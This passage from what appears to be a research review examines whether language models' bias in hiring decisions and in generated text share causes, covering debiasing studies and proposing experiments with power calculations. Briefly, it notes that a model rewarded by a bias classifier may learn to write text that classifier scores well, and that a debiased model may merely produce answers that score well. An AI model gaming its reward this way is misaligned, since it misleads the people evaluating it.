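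GPT-5.2 had both the smallest gap, at 0.2 percentage points, and the smallest share of open answers flagged, at 1.8%. CogVLM and Qwen2.5-VL had almost the same gap, at 2.1 and 2.0 points, yet 21.9% of CogVLM's open answers were flagged, compared with 7.8% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Across the eight models, the correlation between the gap and the share of flagged answers is 0.52. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the data are consistent with either a strong relationship or none.

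The two measures also differ. A model that made equally prejudiced remarks about every group would have many flagged answers but no gap. Llama 3.2 Vision came close to this on multiple-choice questions that nobody could answer from a face. It gave people an unsupported label, such as a profession, 99.0% of the time, but the rate differed by only 0.7 points between groups. An auditor who looked only at gaps would rate it the fairest of the eight models on these questions.

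### From scores to selection

Groups can also receive equal scores but unequal opportunities when only a few candidates can succeed. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) had ten language models score résumés for four jobs. They repeatedly drew pools of eight candidates, one from each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and selected those with the highest scores. They also had the models grade essays by writers from different countries and selected the highest-scoring essays in the same way.

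They tested how well several measures of bias in the scores predicted the demographic parity gap in who was selected. One was the difference in average scores. Another was the *rank-biserial correlation*, which compares every candidate from group *a* with every candidate from group *b*:

rank-biserial correlation = share of pairs in which *a* scores higher − share of pairs in which *b* scores higher

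| Measure of bias in scores | Correlation with selection gap, résumés | Correlation with selection gap, essays |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The average worked well for essays but badly for résumés, which Cyberey and colleagues attribute to the distribution of scores. The essay scores were fairly symmetrical, while most résumés scored high and a few scored very low.

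For example, suppose that nine of ten candidates in group *a* score 0.95 and the tenth scores 0.05, while everyone in group *b* scores 0.86. Both groups average 0.86. But if an employer compares one random candidate from each group and selects the higher scorer, they will pick the candidate from group *a* 90% of the time and the one from group *b* 10% of the time, a gap of 80 percentage points.

### How much of the 0.86 follows from the definition?

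In this example, the rank-biserial correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, exactly the same as the selection gap. That will always be true when an employer picks one of two candidates, one from each group. Group *a*'s selection rate is then the share of pairs it wins, group *b*'s is the share it wins, and the gap is the difference between the two. (Ties don't affect this if the employer breaks them at random.)

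With eight candidates, the two are no longer identical. Suppose group *a*'s candidate scores 0.99 half the time and 0.50 the other half, while the other seven always score 0.75. Group *a* wins half of its pairs against any other group, so the rank-biserial correlation is zero. But with only one place, group *a*'s candidate gets it 50% of the time and each of the others about 7% of the time.

So the correlation of 0.86 was not guaranteed, but a high figure is not surprising, because selection from the top of a ranking and the rank-biserial correlation both depend only on the order of the scores. The difference in averages also depends on the distances between scores, which don't affect such a selection. An auditor should therefore measure bias in the same way that the employer will use the scores. If the employer instead accepts everyone above a fixed cutoff, the auditor should measure the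 gap at that cutoff.

The same lesson applies to small differences in scores, like those in Chen and Xiao's test. They would rarely matter if nearly everyone passed a fixed cutoff. But if 50 strong candidates had almost identical scores and the employer could interview only five, a consistent difference of 0.1 points out of 100 could decide who got an interview.

### Gaps that disappear in an average

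Combining results can also hide a selection gap. Suppose an employer uses a model to fill two kinds of job, and 100 men and 100 women apply for each.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering jobs | 40 | 20 | 20 points in favour of men |
| Care jobs | 20 | 40 | 20 points in favour of women |
| All jobs | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | None |

There is no overall gap between men and women, but a woman who applies for an engineering job is half as likely to be selected as a man. The models that scored AI-written résumés had a similar pattern across occupations.

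This cancellation can also make a model seem to have biased text but fair decisions, if an auditor uses the total for decisions but counts stereotyped adjectives separately for each job. Sivakumar and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the size of the bias in each occupation, regardless of its direction. Cyberey and colleagues similarly square the gaps for different groups before averaging them to rank models.

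### Why the measures might disagree

Two measures can disagree even if decisions and text share a cause, because measurement error weakens correlations. If the errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that comes from real differences between models. If the true correlation is 0.8 and half of the variation in each measure is noise, the observed correlation will be about 0.4. Reliability can be low in bias tests, as Yahia and colleagues' comparison of Pythia models with different random seeds suggests.

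Studies with few models are then likely to miss the relationship. Researchers need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 47 for a correlation of 0.4. The comparisons of text with answers or decisions used seven, eight and ten models. In Jin and colleagues' English results, the correlation of 0.02 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.6. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because models from the same family are not fully independent.

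Testing too few models can't fully explain why studies find no reliable correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested hundreds and still found none, although mismatched stereotypes partly explain their result. The clearest improvements came after researchers used the same stereotypes, data or measure on both sides of the comparison, so mismatched measures are the best-supported explanation for why association tests fail to predict behaviour. "Unknown" answers are a plausible reason for much of the disagreement between stories and multiple-choice questions in Korean, but they explain less of it in English.

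Models may also use partly separate mechanisms to decide and to write. A weak correlation between the two biases across models is poor evidence for this. Suppose every model has the same internal association between men and leadership, but developers have trained some models to ignore it in hiring decisions and others to avoid it in letters. The two biases would be negatively correlated despite their common origin. A strong correlation wouldn't prove a shared mechanism either, since a developer that carefully removes bias from decisions may separately remove it from text.

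Experiments that change something inside a single model or its prompt are more informative. Steering along Fuentes and Mueller's expertise direction changed both hiring rates and the reading level of answers, so one internal variable can affect both. *Automating inequality?* found that giving models more detail about a candidate reduced gender differences in the résumés they wrote, but the bias in their scores remained. The same association could produce both results, so they don't establish that the mechanisms are separate. A model writing a résumé from few facts has to invent the rest, and it can draw on a stereotype to do so until the prompt supplies real details. A model scoring a finished résumé has less to invent, but the stereotype can still affect how much credit it gives for what is there.

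## Whether fixing decisions also fixes text, and how to find out

If biased decisions and biased text share a cause, removing that cause should improve both. A fix that improves only one is harder to interpret, because it may have left the cause in place and changed only how the model uses it in that task. No published experiment seems to have added a fairness penalty to a language model's decisions about people and then measured the text the same model writes, though several studies come close.

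### From one classifier to another

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a repaired classifier stays fairer when someone trains it for a new task. They used RoBERTa, an older model that reads text but can't write it. They first trained it to detect hate speech with a penalty on its use of group words:

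loss = prediction error + α Σ φ(w)²

Here φ(w) is how much the prediction changes when the researchers delete a group word *w*, such as "Muslim", and α sets the strength of the penalty. They then replaced the model's final layer and trained it on a different collection of hate speech without the penalty. The table shows how far the false positive rate for sentences about each group differed from the overall rate, summed over groups, so lower is better. The researchers measured this on test sentences made from templates, not on the posts themselves.

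| Training | Bias score, model for Gab posts | Bias score, model for Stormfront posts |
|---|---|---|
| New collection only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other collection first, no penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other collection first, with penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| New collection only, with penalty | 4.2 | 3.8 |

On these test sentences, most of the improvement came from the extra training data. For the Gab model, the earlier penalty lowered the score by only 1.8 points, less than the variation between runs. On the posts themselves, the earlier penalty lowered a similar score from 47.5 to 42.7 for Gab but made no real difference for Stormfront, though these figures come from far fewer examples. Some of the earlier penalty's effect may have carried over to the new task, but a penalty on the new task worked much better.

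Results were more mixed when the task changed. The researchers trained RoBERTa to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies, then to work out whom a pronoun refers to. On the pronoun task, its accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 8.0 points without the occupation training and 10.5 points with it. When the occupation training also discouraged the model from representing gender internally, the gap was 9.3 points. This removed about half of the increase, but the model was still more biased than it was without the occupation training.

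Jin, Barbieri and colleagues also looked at why a repair can last. The group words had little influence on the repaired model's predictions, and small changes to the parameters barely altered that influence, so later training had little immediate effect on it.

The effects of *Open-DeBias* (2025), a more recent method, also carry over between tasks. The paper reports that training on multiple-choice questions reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences in CrowS-Pairs. It calls this test open-ended, but the models only ranked sentences that the researchers gave them.

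### From multiple-choice answers to free text

The closest study to the missing experiment used speech models, which take the user's voice as input and so receive a signal of gender with every request. *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely, 2025) trained three such models on multiple-choice questions to always choose the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or a neutral one. It then tested them on other multiple-choice questions and on four writing tasks: therapy advice, career advice, a promotion decision with a written justification, and a bedtime story. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had trained a model on multiple-choice answers and tested for this kind of transfer.

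The models learned the answers they were trained to give almost perfectly, but the behaviour carried over poorly even to other multiple-choice questions. After Qwen2-Audio learned to choose anti-stereotyped answers about occupations, its share of such answers on a second test fell from 43% to 41% for female voices and rose from 50% to 59% for male voices. After LLaMA-Omni learned to give neutral answers, it often responded to the second test with "None of the above", which was not an option.

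In the writing tasks, another language model rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as leadership and emotional support. Training on anti-stereotyped answers moved some ratings modestly in the intended direction, including the status of the jobs the models suggested. Other ratings didn't change or moved in the opposite direction. Each task used only ten female and ten male voices, so the study could easily have missed moderate changes in the text.

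This is some evidence that fixing a model's answers can leave its text mostly unchanged, but it is weak evidence that biased answers and biased text have separate causes. Training a model to pick a particular kind of option may teach it little else. Training it on real decisions with a fairness penalty would reward it for judging applicants accurately while closing the gap between groups, which might change more of what it has learned.

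In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) worked in the other direction, training models to write responses to biased statements and then testing them mainly on multiple-choice questions and pairs of sentences. The responses followed steps from psychology, such as recognising a stereotype, imagining someone who contradicts it and describing that person in detail. Training alone reduced bias only modestly, and having a model revise its own answer with the same steps worked better. When the examples covered only gender, the method still reduced other kinds of bias by up to 14.8%. The researchers say they can't tell whether the models process social information differently or have become better at producing answers that score well.

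*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often increased another, such as religious bias. Sivakumar and colleagues found that most debiasing prompts barely changed which occupations a model linked with men or women. The correlation between the model's original associations and its answers with these prompts stayed at about 0.96.

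### Rewarding fair text

A fairness penalty requires a measurable gap in decisions. For text, developers can instead have a classifier score each response and train the model to raise the score. Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 to reduce regional, ethnic and occupational prejudice found in China. The model wrote four responses to each prompt. The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), made responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

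The reward combined fairness with the quality of the writing:

R = (w_fair · R_fair + w_form · R_form) / (w_fair + w_form)

R_fair is the probability, as estimated by a separate classifier, that the response is neutral rather than biased. R_form is a weighted average of relevance (30%), suitable length (25%), not copying the prompt (20%), fluency (15%) and lack of repetition (10%). The weight on fairness rose from 0.6 to 1.4 during training, while the weight on form fell from 1.2 to 0.8.

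Suppose one response scores 0.9 for fairness and 0.5 for form, and a second scores 0.6 for fairness and 0.9 for form. Early in training, the first earns a reward of 0.63 and the second 0.80, so the model learns to prefer the better-written response. Late in training, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.71, so it learns to prefer the fairer one.

The average fairness score rose from 0.74 to 0.93, with almost no loss of fluency. But Deng and Ji seem to have measured fairness with the same classifier that supplied the reward, so the model may partly have learned to write text that this classifier scores highly. The reward also scores each response separately. If the model writes a detailed letter for one applicant and a short, polite one for another, the classifier could label both neutral. To target a difference between groups, a reward would have to compare matched texts, for example by penalizing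 differences in their scores. Deng and Ji did not test whether the model's decisions changed.

### When closing one gap widens another

Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, avoided this circularity by using different models to rewrite texts, choose between rewrites and evaluate the results. The study used messages about climate change that language models had written for particular audiences. It compared 660 pairs of messages for men and women, and 1,980 pairs for different age groups. (The age pairs came from 330 sets of four messages, so they are not independent.)

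The target was the gap in a *Persuasion Bias Index*, which a program calculates from the words in each message:

index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × commands

Simple word edits cut the average gap in this index from 0.727 to 0.309 for gender and from 0.744 to 0.298 for age. Two evaluators, Gemma and Olmo, then rated how much the messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directness and warmth, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average difference grew after the word edits, and it also grew when the model Qwen rewrote the messages to close the same gap.

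| Method | Gender, Gemma | Gender, Olmo | Age, Gemma | Age, Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | +0.053 | +0.063 | +0.041 | +0.053 |
| All Qwen rewrites | +0.090 | +0.103 | +0.068 | +0.094 |
| Qwen rewrites that passed a filter | +0.033 | +0.046 | +0.027 | +0.038 |

This can happen because the index adds scores for different qualities. Suppose one message scores 0.6 for agency and 0.2 for certainty, and the other scores 0.2 for both. Adding 0.4 of certainty to the second message makes the totals equal. But the messages now differ in certainty as well as agency, and a reader might find them less alike than before.

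Rewriting worked better when a third model, DeepSeek, accepted only edits it rated as making a pair more alike. The best method that edited one message per pair reduced the average difference for gender by 0.022, as measured by Gemma. Most of its advantage over a simpler rule came from editing more pairs, not from better choices of which message to edit.

These changes are all small, and readers might not notice them. In a check with one human annotator, the correlation between human and model ratings was only 0.21 to 0.35. The two evaluators' ratings also often disagreed on individual pairs, but both sets showed that closing the index gap made the messages less alike overall. If improving one measure of text can worsen another, researchers who fix decisions should choose their text measures in advance and use an evaluator that was not used in the training.

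### Putting decisions and text on one scale

A gap in approval rates is hard to compare with a gap in warmth. One solution is to break each disparity into the routes that produce it, using the same units for both outputs. This method comes from research on causal fairness, and *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies it to generated stories.

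Let x₀ and x₁ be two groups, such as men and women, and let Y be an outcome, such as being shortlisted. W stands for characteristics that group membership may affect, such as education. Background characteristics, such as age, may differ between the groups without being caused by membership. Y(x₁, W(x₀)) is the outcome if the employer sees a woman with the education she would have had as a man. The total gap has three parts:

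- direct effect = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀] − E[Y(x₀) | x₀]
- indirect effect = E[Y(x₁) | x₀] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀]
- spurious effect = E[Y(x₁) | x₁] − E[Y(x₁) | x₀]

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when only the gender that the employer sees changes. The indirect effect is the further change when the person's education also changes to match. The spurious effect is the rest of the gap in average outcomes between the groups, which comes from background differences such as age. The three effects add up to the full gap, E[Y | x₁] − E[Y | x₀].

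Suppose a model shortlists 20% of young men without a degree. A degree adds 30 percentage points, being older adds 10, and being a woman subtracts 5. Half of the men and 40% of the women have degrees, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women are older. So the model shortlists 41% of men and 31% of women. The direct effect is −5 points, the indirect effect is 30 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −3 points, and the spurious effect is 10 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −2 points.

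Now suppose the model receives only each person's gender and age, and writes a story about their education and whether an employer shortlists them. It treats the characters as it treated the applicants, but gives degrees to 50% of the men and 30% of the women.

| Part of the gap | Decisions about real applicants | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −5 points | −5 points |
| Indirect effect, through education | −3 points | −6 points |
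| Spurious effect, through age | −2 points | −2 points |
| Total | −10 points | −13 points |

The extra three points come from the education the model invented. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) proves the general version. When a model only makes a decision, it replaces just the real-world mechanism that turns a person's characteristics into an outcome. When it writes, it can also replace the mechanisms that produce those characteristics.

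The comparison also helps show where a difference between the two tasks comes from. If gender has a larger direct effect in stories than in decisions when other characteristics are identical, the model treats gender differently when it writes. If only the indirect effect differs, the model may treat gender the same way in both tasks but invent unequal backgrounds for its characters. The *PNAS* résumé study used similar logic to separate bias in writing from bias in screening.

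Plečko applied the method to ten open models and three US surveys. In real data, Black and Hispanic people were more likely than White people to have diabetes, with a direct effect of +5.7 points and an indirect effect of +2.7. When Qwen 3.5 27B generated everything about the people, the direct effect was −1.8 and the indirect effect was −6.3. Gemma 3 27B made a stereotyped error about monthly marijuana use. The direct effect in real data was −3.8 points, meaning Black and Hispanic people used marijuana less than similar White people, but in the model's stories the direct effect was +4.3 points.

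Okanović and colleagues go further and let a user choose which effects to remove from the text. Their system fits a statistical model to survey data, removes those effects, and draws each person's characteristics from the adjusted data. The language model then writes a story around those characteristics. In the original data, the groups differed by an average of 6.6 points on final outcomes such as salary. With all effects removed, the groups in the stories differed by 0.5 points.

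A user can also keep a route that seems justified, an exception lawyers call *business necessity*. When the researchers allowed differences that passed through education, the gap in the chance of a low salary fell from 9.3 points to 4.2 rather than to zero.

The repair worked about equally well with four different language models, but that isn't evidence that it changed their biases. The statistical model chose the facts, and the language models only wrote them up. Their parameters didn't change, so they would still make the same decisions about other applicants.

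The method also doesn't capture tone automatically, because another language model reads each story and records facts such as education and salary. Two letters could contain the same facts and still praise people differently. Researchers could fix this by having an independent reader decide, from each letter alone, whether to shortlist the person. The results also depend on assumptions about what causes what, and people may disagree about whether a difference that arises through education is fair.

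### Five experiments

The experiments below would use the same real résumés, pairs of names and models to test both decisions and text. For each applicant, a model would give a yes/no decision in one conversation and write a recommendation letter in another, so that neither output could influence the other. Independent readers would see the letters without names or pronouns and decide whom to shortlist. Decision bias and text bias would then both be measured as gaps in shortlisting rates. The model would produce every output at least twice, to show how much results vary by chance.

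The simplest experiment does not require changing the model. Researchers would measure how much each change of name moves the decision margin and how much it changes the readers' view of the letter, then test whether the two effects are largest for the same jobs and names. This avoids comparing a handful of models.

The missing experiment is to fine-tune a model on hiring decisions with a fairness penalty and compare the letters it writes before and after. A second copy would receive the same training without the penalty, because any fine-tuning can change how a model writes. Researchers should also run the reverse experiment, rewarding the model for writing equal letters and then measuring its decisions.

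Researchers could also use hiring prompts to find a single internal direction, remove it both while the model decides and while it writes, and compare the results with those of removing other directions of equal size. Steering along the expertise direction changed both decisions and text, but nobody has shown that a single direction causes a gap between groups in both.

Researchers could also train a new bias into a model, so that they know where it came from. They would invent two groups, such as people from two fictional towns. They would train one copy of the model on decisions that favour one town, then compare the letters it writes about people from each. They would train another copy on letters that favour one town, then test its decisions. Because the towns don't exist, the model has no earlier stereotypes about them. The experiment would show whether bias can spread from one task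 to the other, though not whether existing stereotypes about race or gender do.

The last experiment would train matched models from scratch on open data. Some would train on the original text, and others on text with the links between gender and occupation balanced. All would then get the same post-training so that they could follow instructions. This would be the most expensive experiment, but it would directly test whether pretraining text is a cause of the bias.

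| Experiment | Prediction if the cause is shared | Prediction if the causes are separate | Sign of measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people and models in both tasks | Names and jobs with large decision effects also have large text effects | Each effect is repeatable, but the two are unrelated | An effect doesn't match its own repeat |
| Fairness penalty on decisions | Both gaps shrink more than with no penalty | Only the decision gap shrinks | The text gap changes as much with no penalty |
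| Ablation of one direction | Both gaps shrink, and other directions of equal size have little effect | Only one gap shrinks | Repeated runs differ as much as the ablated and original models |
| Planted bias | Bias learned in one task appears in the other | Bias stays in the task where the model learned it | A copy trained on balanced examples shows an equally large gap |
| Matched training runs | Balancing the text reduces both gaps | Balancing the text reduces only one gap | Runs on the same text differ as much as runs on different text |

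No single row would settle the question. A fairness penalty might train a model to correct its decisions at the last step, so the text gap would remain even if both gaps came from the same association. If ablating one direction then closed both gaps, they would probably have a shared cause that the penalty had left in place. The two tasks can also share an association while each adds its own bias, in which case both gaps would shrink but not disappear.

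### How many cases are enough?

Suppose researchers want to detect a gap of 5 percentage points when about half of the applicants are shortlisted. They want an 80% chance of finding a real gap of this size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With different people in each group, the number needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Near 50%, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025 = 1,570.

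Testing whether a repair *changed* the gap takes more data, because the gaps before and after are both uncertain. If different people are sampled before and after the repair, detecting a fall from 5 points to zero takes about 3,140 people per group in each sample. Detecting a fall from 5 points to 2.5 takes about 12,560 per group in each sample.

Matched pairs can reduce these numbers considerably. If changing the name reverses the decision in 10% of pairs, researchers need only about 306 pairs to detect a 5-point gap:

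n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.05²) / 0.05² = 306

Letters benefit less from pairing, because their wording varies more by chance. Suppose the readers score each letter, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is equivalent to a 5-point gap near 50%. If the scores of paired letters have a correlation of *r*, the number of pairs is

n = 7.85 × 2(1 − r) / 0.1²

By this calculation, a study needs 314 pairs if the correlation is 0.8, but 1,099 if it is 0.3. A study with 300 pairs could therefore detect bias in decisions and miss equally strong bias in letters, which would look like evidence of separate causes. Having the model write several letters per applicant and averaging their scores would make bias in the letters easier to detect.

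Testing more applicants can't make up for too few training runs. If the gap varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers need about seven runs per condition to detect a 5-point change. If the text gap doesn't change significantly after a repair, they should check whether the confidence interval excludes the change they would expect if biased decisions and biased text had a shared cause. If the interval includes that change, the experiment hasn't distinguished between the explanations.
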